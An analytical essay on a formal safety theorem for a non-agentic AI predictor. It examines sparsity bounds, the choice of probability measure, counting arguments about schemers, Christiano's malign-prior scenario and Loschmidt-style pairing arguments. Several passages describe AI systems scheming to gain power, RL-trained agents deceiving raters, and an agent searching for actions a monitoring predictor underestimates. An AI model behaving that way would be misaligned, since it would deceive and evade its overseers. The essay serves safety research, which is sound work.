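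Suppose that the harm depends on m of the d dimensions, and that a predictor can be dangerous only if at least a share v of its squared error lies in them. To pick a random point on the sphere, draw d independent numbers from a bell curve and rescale them so that their squares add up to one. On average, a share b = m/d of the total falls in the m harm dimensions. For any v greater than b, a standard inequality shows that the probability of a share of at least v is no more than

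exp[−(d/2) × (v log(v/b) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − b)))].

Take d = 1,000,000, m = 10,000 and v = 0.02. The average share b is then 0.01, so a dangerous predictor has at least twice the average error in the harm dimensions. The inner bracket is

0.02 × log 2 + 0.98 × log(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0139 − 0.0099 ≈ 0.0039.

Multiplying by half a million gives about 1,957, and e⁻¹⁹⁵⁷ is about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰.

With d = 100, m = 1 and v still at 0.02, the inner bracket is the same, but the multiplier is only 50. The bound is about 0.82, which guarantees little. The actual share of the sphere that passes the threshold is about 16%.

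Both examples have the same ratio of m to d, and in both the exponent is about a fifth of m. So the number of harm dimensions determines the rarity, as long as the threshold is twice the average share. This is a problem for the four-term bound because Bengio and colleagues expect K_B(t) and log N_H(B) to grow in proportion to m too. If those two terms together exceed a fifth of m, they outweigh the sparsity. For example, if each of the 10,000 harm-relevant errors could take either of two forms, and every combination was a separate harmful pattern, log N_H(B) would be 6,931. The bound would then be useless, because the exponent is only 1,957.

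The strength of the result depends heavily on how much of its error a predictor must have in particular dimensions to cause harm. If a dangerous predictor needs 10% of its error in the same 10,000 dimensions, the exponent rises to about 72,000 and the bound falls to about 10⁻³¹⁰⁰⁰. At this higher threshold, the terms that grow with m have much less effect.

This share probably varies with the loss. Suppose a harm needs one unit of squared error in the harm dimensions. A predictor with 50 units in total needs a share of 2%, but one with 200 units needs only 0.5%, which is below the average share of 1%, so the inequality no longer applies. R_shell is the largest dangerous share in any band, so a single bad band at high loss could spoil the main theorem. Bengio and colleagues also give a version that weights each band by the probability that training is currently in it, so bands stop mattering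 once training has left them.

Real loss bands aren't round either. If some kinds of error barely raise the loss, the band stretches far in those directions. Suppose errors in the 10,000 harm dimensions add a hundredth as much loss as equally large errors in other dimensions, and that predictors are evenly spread once we rescale the band to make it round. The typical share of squared error in the harm dimensions then rises from 1% to about 50%, and almost every predictor in the band exceeds the 2% threshold.

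Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such flat directions can destroy the sparsity. As a partial safeguard, they require a minimum share of the training queries to concern the harm. This ensures that training covers the harm, but it doesn't ensure that each query or combination of errors has much effect on the loss.

### The fallback result

Readers who don't accept the cap on enrichment can use a simpler result, which Bengio and colleagues give in Appendix A. If the predictor's answers approach the honest posterior as training continues, its guarded deployment approaches that of the posterior. If that ideal deployment stays within A_safe, then

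limit of a(Q_t) as t grows = a(P) ≤ A_safe.

The fallback is based on the assumptions that training converges to P and that a perfectly honest predictor behind the guardrail would be safe enough. It includes no claim about rare predictors or enrichment.

A limit does not show how much training is needed before the risk becomes acceptable. Every real training run stops after finitely many steps, and a predictor might pass through a dangerous stage during training. Bengio and colleagues introduced Theorem 5.26 to cover these intermediate stages. They also note that after any finite amount of training, there may be rare queries on which the predictor is confident and wrong.

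### Testing the constants

Researchers cannot compute R_shell or C_bad directly. Bengio and colleagues propose a way to show that a claimed value of R_shell is too small. Researchers would initialize many predictors and train many others to learn which loss bands each procedure reaches. They would then look for dangerous predictors within narrow bands, especially those where training spends most of its time. Finding many in a band where the claimed share was tiny would refute the claim.

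Low-loss bands are hard to sample because random initialization almost never produces an accurate predictor. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that physicists use to explore rare energy levels. One candidate is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each training step so that the network keeps moving among low-loss parameter settings.

Failing to find a dangerous predictor proves much less. If a million independent samples from a band included no dangerous predictor, that would show, with 95% confidence, that the dangerous share is below about three in a million. No feasible number of samples could confirm a share as small as 10⁻⁸⁵⁰. Bengio and colleagues accept that such probes can refute a small R_shell but can't certify one. Certification would also need a structural argument or some reliable way to sample the bands.

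Researchers could also test enrichment by checking whether gradients, curvature and the other information available to training predict which networks within a single loss band are dangerous. If they do, K_B(t) is large. The definition of danger uses a posterior that nobody can compute, so researchers would need a substitute for dangerous networks, such as networks that miss a known set of hazards.

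### Which harms and systems the theorem covers

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The result does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, larger agents built on the predictor, hostile queries, data chosen to steer the posterior, or interactions between several predictors.

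The inequality still holds when a single mistake can cause the harm, but it gives little reassurance in that case. If one wrong answer can cause H, and 1% of the predictors in some band give that answer and let it past the guardrail, then R_shell is at least 1%. The argument for a small R_shell works only when the harm requires many errors that fit together.

Bengio accepts that the design doesn't fully solve the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a network to report what it represents internally. The theorem doesn't need a full solution because it concerns only what the predictor outputs. Hidden knowledge matters for the theorem only if it leads to dangerous answers.

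The theorem does not cover today's leading AI agents because their developers train them by reinforcement on outcomes. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* explains that models first learn to imitate human text and then go through *reinforcement learning*, in which trial and error makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Some of the rewards are for completing tasks in the outside world or winning the approval of human raters. Such rewards depend on the effects of the model's outputs, which LawZero's training rules forbid. If deceiving a rater earns more reward than telling the truth, training directly favours deceptive models, and it is no longer reasonable to expect C_bad to be small.

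The theorem could still matter for these agents if a separately trained predictor monitored them. A capable agent might then search for actions whose risk the predictor underestimates. This search would produce hostile queries, which the theorem does not cover.

As of early December 2026, no published reply appears to address Theorem 5.26, and the available criticism mostly concerns earlier versions of the programme. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post that predates the theorem, predicts that the project will run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* examines an earlier bound on harm and the original proposal for Scientist AI. It objects that the guarantee covers only a bare predictor, but anyone can add *scaffolding*, the surrounding code that turns predictions into actions. On this view, nothing in the predictor stops people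 from adding such code, so preventing it would be a matter of governance.

Bengio and colleagues partly answer this objection in the 2026 paper. They allow scaffolding but require it to select outputs by explicit criteria that people can audit. They don't prove that an agent built this way would be safe, and the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from running the trained predictor without the guardrail.

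## Which probability measure to use

"Dangerous systems are rare" has no definite meaning until somebody chooses a probability measure, and natural choices can give very different answers. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand illustrated the problem in 1889 with a puzzle about an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle. He asked for the probability that a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle.

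- Pick two random points on the circle and join them. If we turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first point, the chord is longer than a side only if the second point lands on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the answer is 1/3.
- Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to the radius there. The chord is long enough if the point is less than halfway out, so the answer is 1/2.
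- Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint. The chord is long enough if this point falls within a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The answer is 1/4.

All three methods follow the *principle of indifference*, under which we give possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle doesn't specify which quantity to treat as uniformly distributed. The disagreement disappears once we know how somebody draws the chords. A person who picks the endpoints by spinning a pointer twice will get a long chord about a third of the time.

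For learned systems, we could define a probability measure over functions, weights or programs. Werndl requires a justification of a measure to start from premises that are at least potentially more plausible than just assuming the measure. For a gas, the laws of motion help provide such premises because they preserve volume in the space of possible states. Training is supposed to move probability towards networks with low loss, so a measure on networks needs some other justification.

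### Three measures on one small problem

The first candidate is the uniform measure over functions. It gives every possible assignment of outputs to inputs the same probability, whether or not it has any pattern.

The second is the initialization distribution over weights. It gives each function the probability that a freshly initialized network computes it.

The third measure uses description length. We fix a programming language and give a program of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so a program that is ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. A function's weight is the total weight of all the programs that compute it.

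A toy example shows how much the choice of measure matters. A guardrail receives eight kinds of request, which differ in three yes-or-no features, and answers "withhold" or "permit". All eight are dangerous, so the safe rule is "always withhold". The training data covers five of them, all labelled "withhold". The guardrail could answer the other three in 2³ = 8 ways, so eight functions fit the training data.

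Under the uniform measure, "always withhold" has probability 1/8, and the guardrail permits each unseen request with probability 1/2. The five examples make no difference to the other three. (The no-free-lunch theorem generalizes this point.)

Under a description-length measure, "always withhold" could get much more weight because it is short. If its description is about 2.8 bits shorter than each of the other seven, it gets seven times the weight of each, or half the total.

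The answer for the initialization distribution depends on the network. A very simple network, for example, might have one weight for each of the three features, drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero. It adds up the weights of a request's features, permits the request if the total is above zero, and otherwise withholds. Before we consider any examples, this network computes "always withhold" with probability 1/8, because all three weights must be negative. The uniform measure over all 256 functions would give 1/256.

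The next step is to keep only the starting networks that fit the five examples. If the examples include the three requests with exactly one feature, every weight must be negative, and "always withhold" has probability 1. If those three requests are the unseen ones, the examples require only that every pair of weights adds up to less than zero. This happens when all three weights are negative (probability 1/8) or when exactly one is positive but smaller in size than both of the others (probability 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/8). Half of the networks that fit the examples therefore always withhold.

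Favouring simple functions has helped so far. But suppose the five seen requests are harmless and labelled "permit", while the three unseen ones are dangerous. The constant rule that gets the half share of the probability is now "always permit". The same happens under the initialization distribution if we swap the network's two outputs to match. The table gives the probability of a completely safe guardrail in each version, with the single-feature requests unseen.

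| Measure | All eight requests are dangerous | Only the three unseen requests are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over functions | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Description length | 1/2 | 1/14 |
| Initialization | 1/2 | 0 |

The result is zero because the simple network cannot refuse all three single-feature requests while permitting every combination of them. A preference for simple functions makes a system safer only when the safe rule is simpler than the dangerous rules that fit the same data.

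Description length also depends on the language. A program written in one general-purpose language will run in another if we put an interpreter in front of it, so the lengths of a function's shortest descriptions in the two languages differ by at most the length of an interpreter. But if the interpreter takes 100 bits, the function's weight can differ between the two languages by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰. An estimate that one system in a million is dangerous could easily change with the language.

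### Counting goals and counting functions

The best-known dispute about measures in AI safety concerns an argument for danger, namely that training will produce a *schemer*, a system that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith distinguishes two versions of this argument. In the strict version, more of the possible high-reward systems are schemers than non-schemers, so training will probably select a schemer.

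Carlsmith puts more weight on a "hazy" version, because training might favour one whole class of systems over another. Suppose a town has ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican one, and we don't know which cuisine Bob prefers. Treating each restaurant as equally likely gives a 91% chance that Bob ate Chinese food, while treating each cuisine as equally likely gives 50%. The hazy version therefore claims only that there seem to be many ways for a system to end up as a schemer, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless we can explain why training would avoid it. Carlsmith concedes that this reasoning isn't especially principled.

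In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parallel argument that reaches a false conclusion. A network *overfits* if it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. Functions that generalize have to be fairly specific, while functions that overfit can do almost anything on new inputs, so counting functions suggests that training will nearly always produce a network that overfits.

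Belrose and Pope describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, which makes about 10^(430,100,828) functions from pairs to sums. About 10^(430,096,561) of them fit all 992 examples. A function drawn uniformly at random from these would get a new sum right about once in 20,000 attempts. Belrose and Pope report that standard software could not compute the share of these functions that would get more than half of the new sums right. Calculated with logarithms, the share is roughly 10^(−185,000,000), yet networks trained on the problem do generalize.

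Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference. They argue that it works for coins and dice because people design them that way. Even a die's orientations are not all equally likely, since it almost never comes to rest on a corner. They apply the same criticism to the hazy version, because there also seem to be many ways to overfit. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

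Belrose and Pope also consider a restricted principle from the philosopher Michael Huemer, which applies indifference only to the variables that explain the others. If a network had a separate slot for its goal, and the contents of that slot explained its behaviour, it might make sense to spread probability over goals. But they think networks learn many habits that different situations trigger, and that "goal" is a label people attach to the resulting behaviour. If weights explain functions and functions explain apparent goals, Huemer's principle would apply indifference to the weights instead.

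In the discussion of the post, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the real mistake was to count functions, because a sound argument has to count the algorithms that implement them. For example, if a rule needs only 8 bits of a 20-bit program, the other 12 can take any values, so 4,096 programs implement it. If a rule needs 18 bits, only four programs do. Giving each program equal weight therefore favours simple functions and predicts that a learner will generalize.

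Belrose objected that this reasoning concerns an idealized learner, and that nobody had shown it applies to neural networks. Hubinger agreed that the weights of actual networks would be good to count, but thought researchers did not yet understand them well enough to do so.

The addition example shows that a uniform measure over functions is useless for predicting what training will produce, but it is weaker evidence about scheming. Researchers could see that the overfitting prediction was wrong because an overfitted network fails on new test questions. A schemer would answer those questions correctly to avoid exposure, so good test results are much weaker evidence against scheming. Defeating the counting argument also doesn't justify a figure as low as 0.1%. Belrose and Pope need their separate claims about training to support that figure. One is that networks favour functions whose outputs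 change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues.

Carlsmith also gives arguments that do not begin by counting finished systems. For example, a long-term goal might form early in training because it happens to go along with good performance, then motivate scheming once the system understands its situation. Carlsmith still suspects that these more specific arguments often rely on some version of the counting argument.

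### Simple goals and random desires

Replacing a count with a preference for simplicity still leaves open how to measure simplicity. Carlsmith reports that Hubinger measures it by the length of the code needed to write an algorithm, but one could also measure it by the number of weights a network uses to encode the algorithm. The second measure has a clearer connection to training, because weights that aren't needed for one task can be used to improve performance on another.

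The simplicity argument for scheming is that a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so training can select a very simple one. Carlsmith uses a rough calculation to suggest that a simpler goal may save few weights. Suppose a network with a trillion weights devotes at most 1% of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million weights, or a millionth of the network. A capable system also needs these concepts to understand the world whatever its goal, so pursuing honesty may require extra weights only to connect an existing concept to the system's motivations.

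Belrose and Pope add that "simple" sometimes just means "probable". If a language is efficient because it gives short descriptions to probable hypotheses, we need to know which hypotheses are probable before we can say which are simple. They also construct a simplicity argument for overfitting. A network that overfits could return the same answer to every new input, which is simpler than doing addition.

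In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random. Gallow finds that such an agent is more likely to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or give it more choices later. He finds no similar general tendency for the agent to acquire resources or improve itself. Gallow concludes that these results support predictions of catastrophe only weakly at best.

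A simple case shows why an agent with random desires tends to prefer later choices. The agent can accept outcome A now, or wait and then choose between B and C. If we draw its values for the three outcomes independently from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the agent waits with probability 2/3. But if B and C differ only in a detail that never matters to the agent, they always have the same value, and the probability falls to 1/2. The result therefore depends on which outcomes we treat as separate, even when desires are random.

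### Does the criticism also defeat arguments for safety?

The criticism defeats any argument that goes directly from "few functions are dangerous" to "training will probably produce a safe one". Functions that add correctly are also extremely rare, yet training finds them. In Bengio's Go example, a random player wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰, but we can't infer anything from this about a player trained to win.

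Bengio and colleagues can reply that training rewards accuracy and does not reward danger, but it does not directly reward generalization either. Every function that fits all 992 addition examples has the same training loss, whatever it does with other sums. Yet if a trained network gets more than half of those other sums right, training has made functions of this kind more probable by a factor of at least about 10^(185,000,000), compared with the uniform distribution over functions that fit.

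The enrichment might be far smaller relative to the initialization distribution, because that distribution can favour simple functions from the start, as we saw with the toy guardrail. But the safety argument has to use the same measure for both of its premises, that dangerous networks are rare and that enrichment is modest. Dangerous networks look extremely rare when we spread probability evenly over functions, but training can then cause enormous enrichment. A modest cap on enrichment is more plausible when we start from the initialization distribution, but then it is hard to establish that dangerous networks are rare.

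LawZero's main theorem uses one measure, the initialization distribution, for both R_shell, the largest dangerous share in any loss band, and C_bad, the cap on enrichment, so it does not depend on indifference. The difficulty returns when Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small. They assume independent errors to get their illustrative figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, and they start their four-term bound from the neutral, roughly uniform reference distribution.

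### Strategic agents in a description-length prior

LawZero uses a description-length measure as the prior that defines the predictor's target. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a prior of this kind could give considerable weight to strategic agents.

A short program can specify simple laws of physics and run them for a very long time. Intelligent beings might evolve in the simulated universe, even though the program contains no description of them. These beings might work out that somebody elsewhere uses programs like theirs to make predictions. They could then make their universe output accurate predictions for a long time, and then a false one when doing so would give them influence.

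Such a program competes with honest descriptions of our world. If the shortest honest program takes 1,000 bits, and a strategic program that fits the data equally well takes 990, the strategic one gets 1,024 times as much weight. Nobody knows the real lengths, so the argument shows only that preferring short programs does not rule out strategic ones.

Carlsmith thinks it is extremely unclear how relevant this scenario is to present neural networks. Belrose and Pope dismiss it because the idealized learner it involves cannot exist. Their objection applies less to LawZero's design, because LawZero is deliberately aiming for a posterior over programs, even though its network could only approximate that posterior.

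Bengio and colleagues call the prior neutral because it does not favour or penalize a hypothesis according to the effects of deploying the predictor. Christiano's scenario does not need the prior to favour hypotheses in this way, because the strategic programs gain weight by being short and accurate. Bengio and colleagues also expect mechanisms that could support a difficult harmful plan to fill only a small part of the space of models, since most mechanisms lack the necessary coordination. But a description-length measure gives shorter programs more weight, so one short program can outweigh an enormous number of long ones.

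They also argue that the posterior can contain a model of a malicious agent without being malicious itself. If that model became the dominant explanation of the data, people could discover it by asking the predictor to explain the data. A posterior that gave the agent substantial weight would also assign a high probability to the harm the agent might cause, so the guardrail would withhold more answers.

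This reply works well for an agent within the world the model describes, such as a criminal who plants false records. In Christiano's scenario, the agents control what the model predicts, so they could make it give the harm a low probability. LawZero's definition of danger relies on the same posterior, so it would not catch this. Asking for explanations might still expose the problem if the predictor could put the strategic hypothesis into words.

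The designers could also penalize programs that take a long time to run. Simulating the history of a universe takes an enormous amount of computation, so the penalty would greatly reduce the weight of Christiano's programs. It would also change the prior, and the new prior would need its own justification.

### More queries than weights

The number of dimensions is a further problem for LawZero's neutral reference. Bengio and colleagues represent a predictor as a list of probabilities, one for each possible query, so the space of predictors has as many dimensions as there are queries. A loss band has roughly one fewer, or fewer still if it is much narrower in some directions than in others. But a network can vary in at most as many independent ways as it has weights.

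There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible queries of up to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, while a large network might have 10¹² weights. Bengio and colleagues do not work out the consequences of this mismatch, so the calculations below go beyond their paper.

Consider a network with one weight w that answers two queries with the probabilities

1/(1 + e⁻ʷ) and 1/(1 + e⁻²ʷ).

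Each pair of answers is a point in a square. As w varies, the point traces a curve, which has no area. A uniform distribution over the square therefore gives the curve probability zero, although every predictor the network can produce lies on it. More generally, when the answers depend smoothly on fewer weights than there are queries, the predictors the network can produce have zero volume in the space of all predictors. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so in practice their share is extremely small rather than exactly zero.

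The initialization distribution puts all its probability on this reachable set, so it is not absolutely continuous with respect to a uniform reference over the whole space, and no finite number bounds their density ratio. Bengio and colleagues avoid an immediate contradiction by comparing the two distributions only on sets of predictors whose errors fit a harmful pattern closely enough, which can have positive volume. Their *initialization distortion* term, K_B^μ, must account for the whole difference between the two distributions on those sets.

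That difference can be enormous. Suppose the one-weight network answers 100 queries, its answer to query k is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵏʷ), and the harmful pattern is that all 100 answers fall below 0.1. For simplicity, this example ignores loss bands. A uniform distribution over lists of answers gives the harmful pattern a probability of 0.1¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The network produces the pattern whenever w is below about −2.2, which has a probability of about 23% if w starts from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The distortion term must then be at least 229, which cancels nearly all of the 230 that the sparsity term provides.

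Bengio and colleagues suggest starting with answers close to one half. In this example, if the standard deviation is 0.5, about six starting networks in a million give all 100 answers below 0.1. That is far less than 23%, but still vastly more than the calculated 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

The same cancellation follows from the definitions. Write s for the share of initialized networks in a loss band that fit some harmful pattern. The neutral reference gives the pattern a share of at most exp(−d_B × Ψ_B). The distortion term must make up the difference, so

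K_B^μ − d_B × Ψ_B ≥ log s.

The two terms together cannot give a bound below s. To show that the distortion is small enough for the bound to be useful, we would need independent evidence that s is small, which is most of what the sparsity calculation was supposed to establish.

At realistic sizes, the neutral figure can be too small to be a share of actual networks. With 10¹² weights of 16 bits each, there are at most 2^(1.6 × 10¹³) different networks. If all were equally probable, a single dangerous one would have a share of about e^(−1.1 × 10¹³). The earlier example of a round loss band had a sparsity of about 0.002 per dimension, which over 10⁴⁷⁰ dimensions gives a neutral figure of about e^(−2 × 10⁴⁶⁷). This is far smaller than the share of one network, so either no network in the band fits the harmful pattern, or the distortion term must cancel almost the entire exponent.

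LawZero could repair the bound by placing the reference distribution only on predictors that the network can produce. The general sparsity assumption that Bengio and colleagues make allows this, because it does not require a perfectly uniform sphere. But they could no longer get the exponent from the calculation for a round band, and would have to show in some other way that harmful patterns are rare among the predictors the network can produce. They would also face Bertrand's problem again, because they would have to decide whether to spread the reference evenly over weights or over answers.

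The main theorem avoids the mismatch because it uses the initialization distribution directly. That distribution has the best justification of the measures considered here because it describes how training begins, but it is also the one for which nobody has yet shown that dangerous predictors are rare at low loss.

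## The reversibility objection

A measure can treat safe and dangerous systems exactly alike, in which case counting systems cannot show that either kind is more probable. Josef Loschmidt raised the same problem in physics in 1876, when he objected to Boltzmann's explanation of why gases spread. Replies to Loschmidt add an assumption about how the gas starts. A safety argument of the same form needs some other reason to favour safe systems.

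### Loschmidt's pairs

Loschmidt imagined a gas in which one molecule has all the energy and the others stand still. Collisions spread the energy until the gas reaches equilibrium. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* explains that if every velocity then reversed, the molecules would retrace their paths until one of them had all the energy again. Newton's laws allow the reversed motion as well as the original.

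The exact version of the objection uses a map R, which reverses every velocity, and a map T, which advances the system by one second under the laws of motion. If T takes a microstate X to Y, it also takes RY to RX. R preserves phase-space volume because it only changes the signs of the velocities, and T preserves it by Liouville's theorem. R does not move any molecule or change the energy, so a microstate and its reverse have the same entropy.

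Now take the set of all microstates X whose entropy will rise over the next second. Each has a partner, RTX, whose entropy will fall by the same amount over the next second. The partners fill the same volume as the original set, so over the whole energy surface, falling entropy is exactly as common as rising entropy. The laws of motion and the volume measure therefore cannot explain on their own why we only ever see entropy rise.

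### Counting within a macrostate

Boltzmann accepted that the dynamics alone do not imply the second law, and replied that the initial conditions matter. In Goldstein's version of the reply, badly behaved microstates exist but make up a tiny share of their macrostate.

The 100 molecules from earlier show how this fits with Loschmidt's pairing. The microstates with every molecule on the left fill about 8 parts in 10³¹ of the volume, and nearly all of them will soon spread out. Their reversed partners fill the same tiny volume but are scattered through the far larger region in which the gas already looks even, so only about 8 in 10³¹ of the microstates in that region are about to gather on the left.

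Such partners are also hard to prepare. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* describes simulations of colliding disks in which the programmers reversed every velocity partway through. The disks returned to their starting arrangement when the reversal was exact, but not when it had a small error.

### Why the past needs its own assumption

Counting within a macrostate works equally well in both directions of time. The physicists Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest devised a model that makes this problem easy to see. Two urns hold 100 numbered balls between them, and at each step somebody picks a ball at random and moves it to the other urn.

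Suppose the model has been running for a very long time, and we find 90 balls in the left urn. The next ball will come from the left urn with probability 90%, which would lower the count to 89. But the previous count was also 89 with probability 90%, because in the long run the model goes from 89 to 90 exactly as often as it goes from 90 to 89. The count of 90 is therefore a peak in 81% of cases, with a more even split both before and after it.

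The same reasoning implies that a half-melted ice cube in a glass of water will melt, and also that it formed by itself out of lukewarm water a few minutes ago. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* derives the corresponding result for gases. If the molecules' velocities are independent at one moment, Boltzmann's reasoning implies that entropy increases both forward and backward in time from that moment.

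Physicists get the past right by assuming that the process began in a low-entropy state. Goldstein calls this the hard part of the problem. An experimenter can put a gas in one half of a box only by drawing on other sources of low entropy, which on Earth trace back to sunlight and eventually to the early universe. Goldstein cites Roger Penrose's estimate that the universe's possible initial states fill about one part in 10 to the power of 10¹²³ of the available phase space.

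Richard Feynman thought it ridiculous to explain the universe's low-entropy beginning as a chance fluctuation. A fluctuation should be no larger than it has to be, so we would expect only our immediate surroundings to be orderly, and the next history book we opened would not agree with the last one about Napoleon. History books do agree, so Feynman concluded that physics needs the extra hypothesis that the universe was once more ordered than it is today.

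Hubert writes that a statistical argument breaks the symmetry by separating typical initial conditions from atypical ones. The urn example shows that the statistics alone don't break it, since they are the same in both directions. The symmetry breaks because we apply them to the initial conditions and not to the final ones.

### Where the asymmetry enters a proof

Lanford's theorem about a thin gas of hard spheres shows where the asymmetry comes in. Boltzmann derived his equation by assuming that, at every moment, any two molecules about to collide are statistically independent. Lanford assumed independence only at the start and proved that it remains approximately true for a short time.

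Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) explain the main step in *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics*. Two molecules are independent when they meet if their collision histories have no molecule in common. A molecule's history includes all its earlier collisions and the earlier collisions of every molecule it hit. In a very thin gas, overlapping histories are so rare that their contribution vanishes in the limit.

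This kind of independence usually holds before a collision but not after it, because the two molecules have separate histories until they collide. If we reverse all the velocities, the molecules that have just collided are about to collide again, so the reversed gas violates the assumption that the proof starts from.

For pairs of molecules, the average violation of independence is on the order of one over the number of molecules, or around 10⁻²⁰ for a gas of 10²⁰ molecules. But the violation is concentrated in the few configurations that matter after a reversal. The proof's error estimates reflect this, since they hold uniformly over configurations at the start but only on average later. Bodineau and colleagues regard this weakening as inseparable from irreversibility, not as a defect of the method.

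The theorem applies equally to the past and the future. An independent starting state is still independent after we reverse its velocities, so the same proof shows entropy rising backwards in time from that state. We get entropy rising in a single direction only by placing the independent state at the beginning of the process.

In ordinary air, Lanford's proof covers less than a billionth of a second. Apart from some special cases, this limit stood for almost fifty years. Then Deng, Hani and Ma (2024), in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics*, extended the result to any period over which Boltzmann's equation has a smooth solution. They divide the period into short steps. At each step they separate the independent part of the distribution from the leftover correlations, and they trace those correlations back to time zero. They never assume independence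 at a later time, so the asymmetry still enters only at the start.

Their follow-up, *Hilbert's sixth problem* (2025), continues from Boltzmann's equation to the equations of fluid flow. *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025) objects that nobody has reconciled reversible mechanics with irreversible behaviour for dense systems, and the theorem indeed covers only very thin gases. Mathematicians know that smooth solutions last a long time only in particular cases, such as when a gas starts close to equilibrium.

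### The pairing argument for learned systems

Loschmidt's argument needs only a symmetry that preserves the measure and swaps the two kinds of behaviour, so we can extend it to learned systems. (The extension is not Loschmidt's or LawZero's.) Suppose there is an invertible map on the possible systems that

- preserves the measure,
- leaves every system's training loss unchanged, and
- turns every safe system into a dangerous one, and every dangerous system into a safe one.

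Safe and dangerous systems then have equal measure, so neither class can exceed half of the total. The map also preserves the loss, so the same is true within every loss band, and a lower loss does not improve the odds of a safe system over a dangerous one. If every system counts as either safe or dangerous, LawZero's R_shell is exactly one half.

Under the uniform measure over functions, such a map is easy to find. It keeps a function's answers on the training inputs and flips its yes-or-no answer on every other input. The training loss doesn't change, and neither does the measure, because all functions have equal weight. Suppose there are 101 unseen requests, and a guardrail counts as dangerous if it gets more than half of them wrong. The flip turns a guardrail with 40 wrong answers into one with 61. It pairs every safe guardrail with a dangerous one in this way, so exactly half of the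 functions that fit the training data are dangerous. The same flip pairs up the eight possible guardrails in the earlier toy example.

The flip also gives a short proof of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996 in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Wolpert varied the truth instead of the learned function. Any possible truth can be paired with a second one that agrees with it on the training inputs and disagrees everywhere else. A learner receives the same training data in both cases, so it gives the same answers. Each answer to an unseen yes-or-no question is right in one case and wrong in the other. Averaged over all possible truths, every learner therefore gets half the unseen questions right.

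The pairing is much weaker against claims about harms that need many coordinated errors. Suppose a guardrail is dangerous only if it is wrong on all of 20 particular unseen requests. The flip pairs each such guardrail with one that is right on all 20. But nearly all functions are right on some of these requests and wrong on others, and the flip turns one function of this kind into another. Under the uniform measure, only 1 in 2²⁰ functions, or about one in a million, is dangerous in this sense, and completely reliable ones are equally rare.

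The objection applies to a harm that one wrong answer to one unseen request can cause, because half of the functions give that answer. It does not refute LawZero's claim about coordinated harms.

### What survives when training is irreversible

Loschmidt's original objection does not carry over to training, because gradient descent is not reversible. If each step is small enough and uses the whole dataset, the loss keeps falling until the gradient is zero. In the reversed history the loss would keep rising, which never happens under gradient descent of this kind. Training on random batches makes the loss fall less steadily, but it does not make the reversed history any more plausible. Training also does not preserve volume in the space of weights. There is therefore no reason to expect every training run that ends well to have an equally probable reversed partner.

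The pairing argument still works without reversibility or preservation of volume if two conditions hold. First, the initialization distribution must give any set of networks the same probability as the set of their partners. Second, if a training step takes network Q to Q′ with some probability, it must take Q's partner to Q′'s partner with the same probability. Partners are then equally probable after one step and, by the same reasoning, after every later step. If the pairing swaps safe networks with dangerous ones, half of the finished networks will be dangerous.

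The simple guardrail from the previous section, which permits a request if its feature weights add up to more than zero, can meet both conditions. Suppose no request in the training data has the third feature. The gradient for the third weight is multiplied by that feature's value, which is zero, so training never changes this weight. The weight was equally likely to start out positive or negative, so half of the finished guardrails will permit a request that has only the third feature. A penalty on large weights would shrink this weight without changing its sign, so the share would still be half.

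The result is different for a request with both the first and third features. Suppose training has pushed the first weight down to −5, and the third weight comes from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Only about three finished guardrails in ten million permit this request. Switching the sign of the third weight is still a symmetry of training, but now nearly every guardrail and its partner both withhold.

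### What replaces the low-entropy beginning

For a gas, the low-entropy beginning is an extra fact that selects one member of each of Loschmidt's pairs. A network has no single equivalent, because the data, the architecture and the initialization each contribute to the selection.

Before training, the simple guardrail is equally likely to have a given set of weights or the same set with every sign reversed. Reversing the signs reverses its verdict on every request whose total isn't zero. Labelled examples break this symmetry on the inputs they cover, since only one of the two sets can fit them.

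*Architecture.* The labels affect an unseen input only if the network uses some of the same weights for it as for the training inputs. The guardrail above learned about the mixed request because it adds its weights together. If we replaced it with a lookup table that had a separate weight for each kind of request, training would not change the weights for unseen requests, and the flip would remain an exact symmetry. The trained table would then have a one-half chance of getting each unseen request wrong, however much data it had on other requests.

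Sharing weights can also break the symmetry in the unsafe direction, as in the earlier example where only the unseen requests were dangerous.

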